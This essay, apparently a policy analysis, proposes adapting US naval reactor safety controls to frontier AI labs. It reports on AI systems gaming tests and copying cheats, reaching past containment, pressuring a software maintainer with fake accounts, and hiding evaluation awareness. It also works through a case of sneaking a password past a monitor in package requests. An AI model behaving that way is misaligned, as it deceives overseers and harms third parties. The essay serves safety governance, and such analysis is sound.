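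Written requirements would suit the things a lab fully controls, such as which networks a training run can reach and who may change its permissions. Each requirement needs a recorded reason and an owner who isn't running the project. One naval rule would carry over almost unchanged. According to NASA, NR does not let crews put off a repair just because a backup is available, since the design depends on both components. A lab could likewise require a training run to stop if one of its two monitors fails, even if the other still works.

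Nobody can yet write an equally strict rule about how deceptive a model may be, because nobody can measure deceptiveness reliably. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body, acknowledges a wider version of this problem in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), writing that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks appear earlier, during development. AISI hopes to help companies agree on best practice that could later become formal standards, rather than mandate requirements.

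Until then, a lab that adopted NR's strictness everywhere would spend much of its time granting exceptions. It could instead write temporary requirements for the uncertain areas, each with an owner and an expiry date, after which the stricter default would apply again unless someone renewed the exception. The lab should also report the number of open exceptions publicly, or at least to its board, so that someone asks whether all of them together are still acceptable.

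### A containment change with one dissent

This invented example follows NR's concurrence process. A lab is using reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks. The model works inside a sealed network that holds a copy of a public library of software packages. The lab updates the copy once a month, and many tasks fail because the packages are out of date. The training team wants to add a proxy, a server that would fetch a package from the internet whenever the model requested one.

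The team writes a recommendation without first asking the opinion of the containment lead, who is responsible for the rule against live connections. One member thinks updating the copy every night would work nearly as well. The team records this view in the letter and explains that it rejected the idea because the model could have to wait up to a day for a new package.

The containment lead then proposes approving the proxy if an AI monitor reads every request. She sends the proposal for concurrence to network security, the monitoring team, the evaluation team and the person responsible for the model, and copies the executive who would settle a dispute.

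Three of the four reviewers concur. The monitoring reviewer refuses because a package request also sends information out. If a package name can have 40 characters, drawn from 32 allowed characters, each character carries five bits and each request carries 25 bytes. With 100,000 requests, the model could send out 2.5 megabytes a day. Stealing a terabyte of weights that way would take about 1,100 years, but a password would fit in one request.

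The containment lead replies that the monitor would notice strange names. The reviewer, who runs the monitor, doesn't trust it that far. Companies typically use one advanced AI agent to watch another by reading its actions and reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). While testing models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible. Many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

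The reviewer can't agree with the containment lead, so he writes a one-page dissent. It explains how data could leave, why the monitor may miss it, and what evidence would change his mind. The executive could approve the proxy with the dissent on file, but she orders a two-day test. Security staff get the model's permissions on an isolated copy of the system and try to send out a password without setting off the monitor. They succeed in three of ten attempts.

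The executive chooses the nightly copy, which a separate machine will download and scan, so that no request from the model leaves the network. This differs from what the reviewers signed, so the containment lead circulates a new letter and adds the team that runs the separate machine to the list of reviewers. The process takes about a week, during which the training run continues with its old packages and some tasks fail.

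AISI adopted a similar principle after an incident in its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI later wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [models] behave as expected". A containment rule should not depend on the model's good intentions, and the dissenter in the invented case applied the same reasoning to the monitor.

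Concurrence needs an executive who can follow technical arguments, down to details such as bits and package names. NASA noted that every manager at NR had technical training, even the director of public communications. Concurrence also needs a narrow scope, because a lab makes far too many changes to circulate a letter for each one. Following SUBSAFE's example, the lab could draw a boundary around everything that keeps a model contained or lets people stop it, and require concurrence only for changes inside that boundary.

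Concurrence would require the reviewers to put their names to an opinion, but it wouldn't make them disinterested, because they would still work for the same company and probably own its shares.

### How many inspectors, and whose

NR's two laboratory field offices had about 140 people in 2003 for some 5,500 laboratory employees, or one for every 39. At that ratio, an AI lab with 4,000 employees would have about 100 resident inspectors. That figure is too high, because the naval offices also administered the laboratories' contracts. If a third of their staff did contract work, the AI lab would need about 70 inspectors.

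The naval record also gives a rough idea of what 100 inspectors might do. GAO counted 919 audits in three years. If the offices were about as large then as they were in 2003, which is uncertain, 100 people would manage around 220 audits a year, or four a week. Training runs continue through the night, so some inspectors would have to work shifts. Keeping one person on watch at all times takes about five people on 40-hour weeks, allowing for holidays and illness. Three such posts would use 15 of the 100.

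An inspector headcount based on a laboratory of engineers may also be too low for a company where AI agents do much of the work. A lab of 4,000 people might run many thousands of agents at once, any of which could break a rule. Inspectors would need software to look for patterns in the agents' activity, and they would have to check that software too.

NASA described stop-work authority for field staff at shipyards and training reactors, but not for those at the design laboratories. A frontier lab both designs and runs its models, so its inspectors would need both roles. Stopping a training run is technically easy, since developers save copies of the model and would usually lose only hours of work. But stopping the run doesn't undo what an agent has already done elsewhere. When a naval test engineer stops a test, he also asks the crew to put the plant in a safe condition. A lab would have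 to define its own safe condition in advance, which might require staff to end every agent's processes, cancel its passwords, close outside connections and preserve the logs.

If the computers for a large run cost $5 million a day, a mistaken four-hour halt would waste about $830,000. Inspectors will hesitate to stop a run unless the lab agrees beforehand not to punish a wrong but reasonable stop, as the Navy agreed with its flight deck crews.

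Who employs the resident inspectors matters most. NR's field staff work for the government, which owns the naval laboratories and is their only customer. An AI lab could hire its own resident inspectors immediately, but they would correspond to the naval laboratories' self-checks. Outside inspectors would need either a law or a contract that the company could not quickly cancel.

Inspectors would also need to see more than a finished model's answers. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI systems for deception, argued in May that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Companies can fairly object that every extra person with access could leak or steal something. Inspectors could probably do much of their work with logs and test systems, without being able to copy the weights.

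Government inspectors could make mistakes too. AISI had given the agents in its tests internet access because a real attacker would have it. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An inspector who runs dangerous tests needs containment rules as strict as the lab's.

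### Examinations and reports of small faults

A lab would need to examine only the few hundred of its 4,000 employees who can start, alter or stop a frontier training run. They could take a written test on the containment rules, sit an oral examination by colleagues from another team, and do regular drills. Anyone who failed would lose the relevant permissions until they passed. The lab would need to change the questions often, as the Charleston cheating showed, and it couldn't rely on the written test alone because employees could use an AI system to answer it.

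The drills would probably teach the lab the most. Suppose the security team simulates a model reaching an outside server at three in the morning. OpenAI's 35-second cutoff starts only when someone gives the order. If the engineer on call takes 40 minutes to notice the alarm, find the right person and give the order, the model has 40 minutes to act before the cutoff starts, and only a drill would measure that delay. The obstacle is mostly status, since a lab's most valuable researchers may think they are above being examined. NR avoided that argument by examining people from the day they joined.

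For small faults, a lab could copy NR's three levels. A ten-minute gap in a log would be a deficiency, and an agent's attempt to use a blocked connection would be a near miss. Any unauthorized contact with an outside system would be an incident, even if it did no harm, and the report would go straight to the chief executive.

If agents started 200,000 tasks a day and tried something the system blocked in one of every 1,000, the lab would have 200 near misses a day, too many to hold a fact-finding meeting for each. Staff would have to group them by cause, and might find that 150 came from one badly written task that agents could not finish with the permissions they had. Fixing that task would do more good than correcting the agents.

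Rival companies would find it harder to share these reports than NR's sites do, because the reports might reveal trade secrets or become evidence in a lawsuit. The companies would probably need legal protection for what they share and a neutral body to remove sensitive details.

### A protected term for the head of safety

NR's eight-year term protects its director, not the head of its reactor safety section. Copying NR exactly would therefore protect a lab's chief executive, who is also responsible for its revenue and in some companies already holds enough shares to be secure in the job. A fixed term for the head of safety would be closer to SUBSAFE, which has an independent compliance office.

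The Naval Reactors director's eight-year term would be too long for a safety chief at a frontier AI lab. Someone appointed in 2018 would have started when language models could barely write a coherent page. A term of about four years would outlast most product plans but be short enough to keep the chief's knowledge from going out of date. The chief executive should not control renewal. Only the independent directors should be able to end the term early, and they should publish their reasons. The safety chief would also need a separate budget and access to every incident report.

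Pay matters too, as it did at NR, whose contracts had no bonuses. A head of safety whose wealth depends on the company's share price profits from every successful launch. A high fixed salary would make that person more independent.

A company's board can usually remove an officer at any time, and a contract can only make that expensive. NR's director has stronger protection because the law sets the term. A lab could promise its head of safety something similar, but the promise would be weakest during a financial crisis or a race with a rival, when the head of safety would need it most.

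### How AI differs from reactors

A list of principles that NR presented in 2003 and the Department of Energy published includes "in-depth technical understanding of all aspects of work at all levels" and conservative designs with ample margins. AI developers have neither. Physicists understood the chain reaction well before the first naval reactor ran, and engineers can calculate how hot a fuel element will get, but developers can't calculate from a model's weights what it will do in a new situation. A naval reactor design also stays in service for decades, while labs replace models within months, so a lab has much less time to learn from each one.

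Reactor failures also develop more slowly. NASA reported that naval reactors were unlikely to fail in ways that quickly caused major damage, because of their large margins and long response times. That gives the crew time to notice a problem, consult the written procedure and correct each other. A group of AI agents can take thousands of actions while a person reads one alarm. Signatures and inspections would still be useful before a run starts, but during the run the lab would have to rely more on automatic limits.

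NR has one customer, the Navy, and no competitor that could deliver a submarine reactor sooner. AI labs have rivals, paying users and investors, so every week spent on a dissent hurts them commercially, and they are always somewhat tempted to make an exception.

The largest difference from Naval Reactors may be that an AI lab's product also does work inside the lab. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents. Most gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that honest code could not pass, and forbade them to cheat. Only 4 percent of agents cheated when they could see only honest work by their teammates, compared with 94 percent when they saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

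Circulating every fault report, as NR does, helps sailors avoid repeating mistakes, but it could teach AI agents how to make them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the team's record cheated anyway, and some learned the method from it. A lab could send the full report to people and give agents only the rule, without describing how the cheat worked.

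Warnings worked better, especially early ones. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut that number to 12, and two cut it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite a warning. Replacing the agent also helped. On a new problem, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, but only 39 percent did when a fresh agent took over with the first one's notes. Agents that had seen nothing cheated 32 percent of the time.

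The faulty test was, in NR's terms, an unachievable requirement. When models were given a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86 to 44 percent for one model, but only from 95 to 81 percent for another. AISI saw something similar in a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. A lab that gives agents impossible tasks encourages them to break rules, much as unrealistic exams may have encouraged sailors to.

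Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary work. Cheating also doesn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a model's ranking probably depends on the setting.

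Google DeepMind saw a fast version of this in an experiment with 100 agents that wrote mathematical proofs. One agent found that the automatic checker did not detect when a proof changed the meaning of a theorem's symbols. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. False proofs helped clear the last 34 problems in 27 minutes, tbreak reports. About 24 percent of the agents objected by warning others and filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the false proofs.

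Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which OpenAI's agents shared exploits on a message board. Those agents needed something like stop-work authority. A lab could let any agent freeze a disputed type of result until a person looks at it, a narrow power like a junior sailor's right to abort a landing. The foundation has found no evidence that any of OpenAI's agents tried to report or stop the sharing, so a lab could not count on agents to use this power.

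Agents may also notice when someone is testing them. In AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings found that awareness of a test shaped an actual choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

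Models don't always mention their suspicion either. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which identified tests 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions. (IAPS is a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.)

A ship's crew also knows when the examining board is aboard, so NR sends inspectors without warning to watch ordinary work. The closest equivalent for AI is to monitor models in everyday use, which makes the decline in monitorability that Taylor and colleagues measured troubling. If models keep becoming harder to monitor, passing a test will mean less and there will be no good substitute for testing.

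The table gives a judgment of how well each control would carry over.

| Naval control | How well it would transfer | What would weaken it most |
|---|---|---|
| Named responsibility | Well | One person signing for the work of too many agents |
| Achievable written requirements | Well for containment, poorly for a model's motives | Nobody can measure what the rule is about |
| Concurrence with written dissent | Well for changes to containment | An executive who can't judge the argument |
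| Resident inspectors with stop-work authority | Partly | Access that the company can withdraw |
| Examinations | Well for staff, poorly for models | Models that recognize a test |
| Low reporting thresholds | Well within one lab | Too many reports, and agents that learn from them |
| Protected term for the safety head | Partly | A board that can remove any officer |

### An INPO for AI, a state project and the reliability essays

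Some people want AI labs to borrow a whole institution from the nuclear industry. In October 2026, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Bhardwaj) argued that the largest AI companies are hostages of one another and could follow the nuclear industry's example of self-regulation. The utilities founded INPO, their self-regulatory body, out of much the same fear that an accident at one company would hurt the rest.

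The comparison is weaker on competition. In 1979 most American utilities had local monopolies, so a company lost little by helping another run its reactor well, whereas AI labs compete for the same customers. INPO had dozens of members, but only a handful of labs build the most capable models, and private meetings between them could look like a cartel to antitrust authorities. INPO has also always been backed by a regulator that can close a plant.

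An AI version could still do useful work on subjects that reveal little about how a company trains its models. It could collect reports of containment failures, send visiting teams to examine another lab's halt procedures, and run drills across companies. The Peach Bottom case showed why it should not be the only check.

A centralized state project would resemble NR more closely. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Such a project would have one customer and no domestic rival, and could have a director with a long term. But the commission proposed it as a way to win a race with China, so the pressure to hurry would remain.

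State ownership does not guarantee care. The US Army ran SL-1 and the Soviet state ran its own nuclear submarines, and both had fatal reactor accidents. A single state-run AI project would also put a very powerful technology under very few people, and NR's lack of an outside regulator would be much harder to accept there than in a program that builds ship reactors. A government could get many of NR's benefits by placing inspectors in private labs without taking the labs over.

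Contributors to AI safety forums have argued for several years for a more modest proposal, that AI companies should become high-reliability organizations before they build anything that could cause a catastrophe. They point out that people can be trustworthy and worried about AI without having the habits this kind of work requires. Many of their ideas come from *Managing the Unexpected*, a management book by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe that advises organizations to study near misses, distrust simple explanations and let whoever knows most about a problem decide.

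That advice concerns habits more than formal sign-offs, and some of the essays' examples suggest that habits aren't enough. One commenter described a high-security biology laboratory where staff put off changing the filters and batteries in their protective suits, even though they had completed about a month of safety training and passed an exam. This is a single anecdote, but it resembles the skipped water tests on USS *Hampton*. Another argument from the same discussions is that a company can have only one top priority, and a company that puts reliability first may never get started. If so, outside checks matter more, because they don't depend on the company's priorities.

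### Delay and paperwork

Some of these controls would slow researchers down, and a lab that waited a week for every code change would soon fall behind. But most research never touches the containment boundary. If a lab made 5,000 changes a day and ten of them fell inside the boundary, the other 99.8 percent would go ahead as before. The delays would fall on the changes most likely to cause a long stoppage. OpenAI's halt in September 2026 lasted 11 days, longer than the hypothetical argument over the proxy.

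This doesn't prove that the controls would save time overall, because nobody knows how many stoppages they would prevent. A careful lab could fall behind a careless one, and labs would accept the delays more easily if a law or agreement also covered their rivals. The risk of falling behind is a fairly strong argument against waiting months for perfect evidence before training. It is a much weaker argument against naming a responsible person or recording a dissent, which take almost no time or money.

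The second objection is that procedure turns into paperwork, as it seems to have done with surgical checklists in Ontario. AI makes this more likely because an agent can write a long, convincing safety assessment in minutes. A document's length is therefore no longer a sign that anyone thought hard about it, and a busy reviewer could ask another agent to approve it. A lab could require reviewers to state in their own words what worries them most about a change, and inspectors could pick some of them at random to explain a signature in person. The lab could also make the owner of each requirement justify it every year or delete it.

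To test whether reviewers catch mistakes, a lab's security team could submit a change to the containment with a deliberate flaw once a month, and withdraw it before anyone put it into effect. The lab could then judge roughly how much to trust reviewers' signatures by the share of flaws they caught over a year. If they caught only two of the twelve, it should shorten the list of changes that need review and give the reviewers more time for each.
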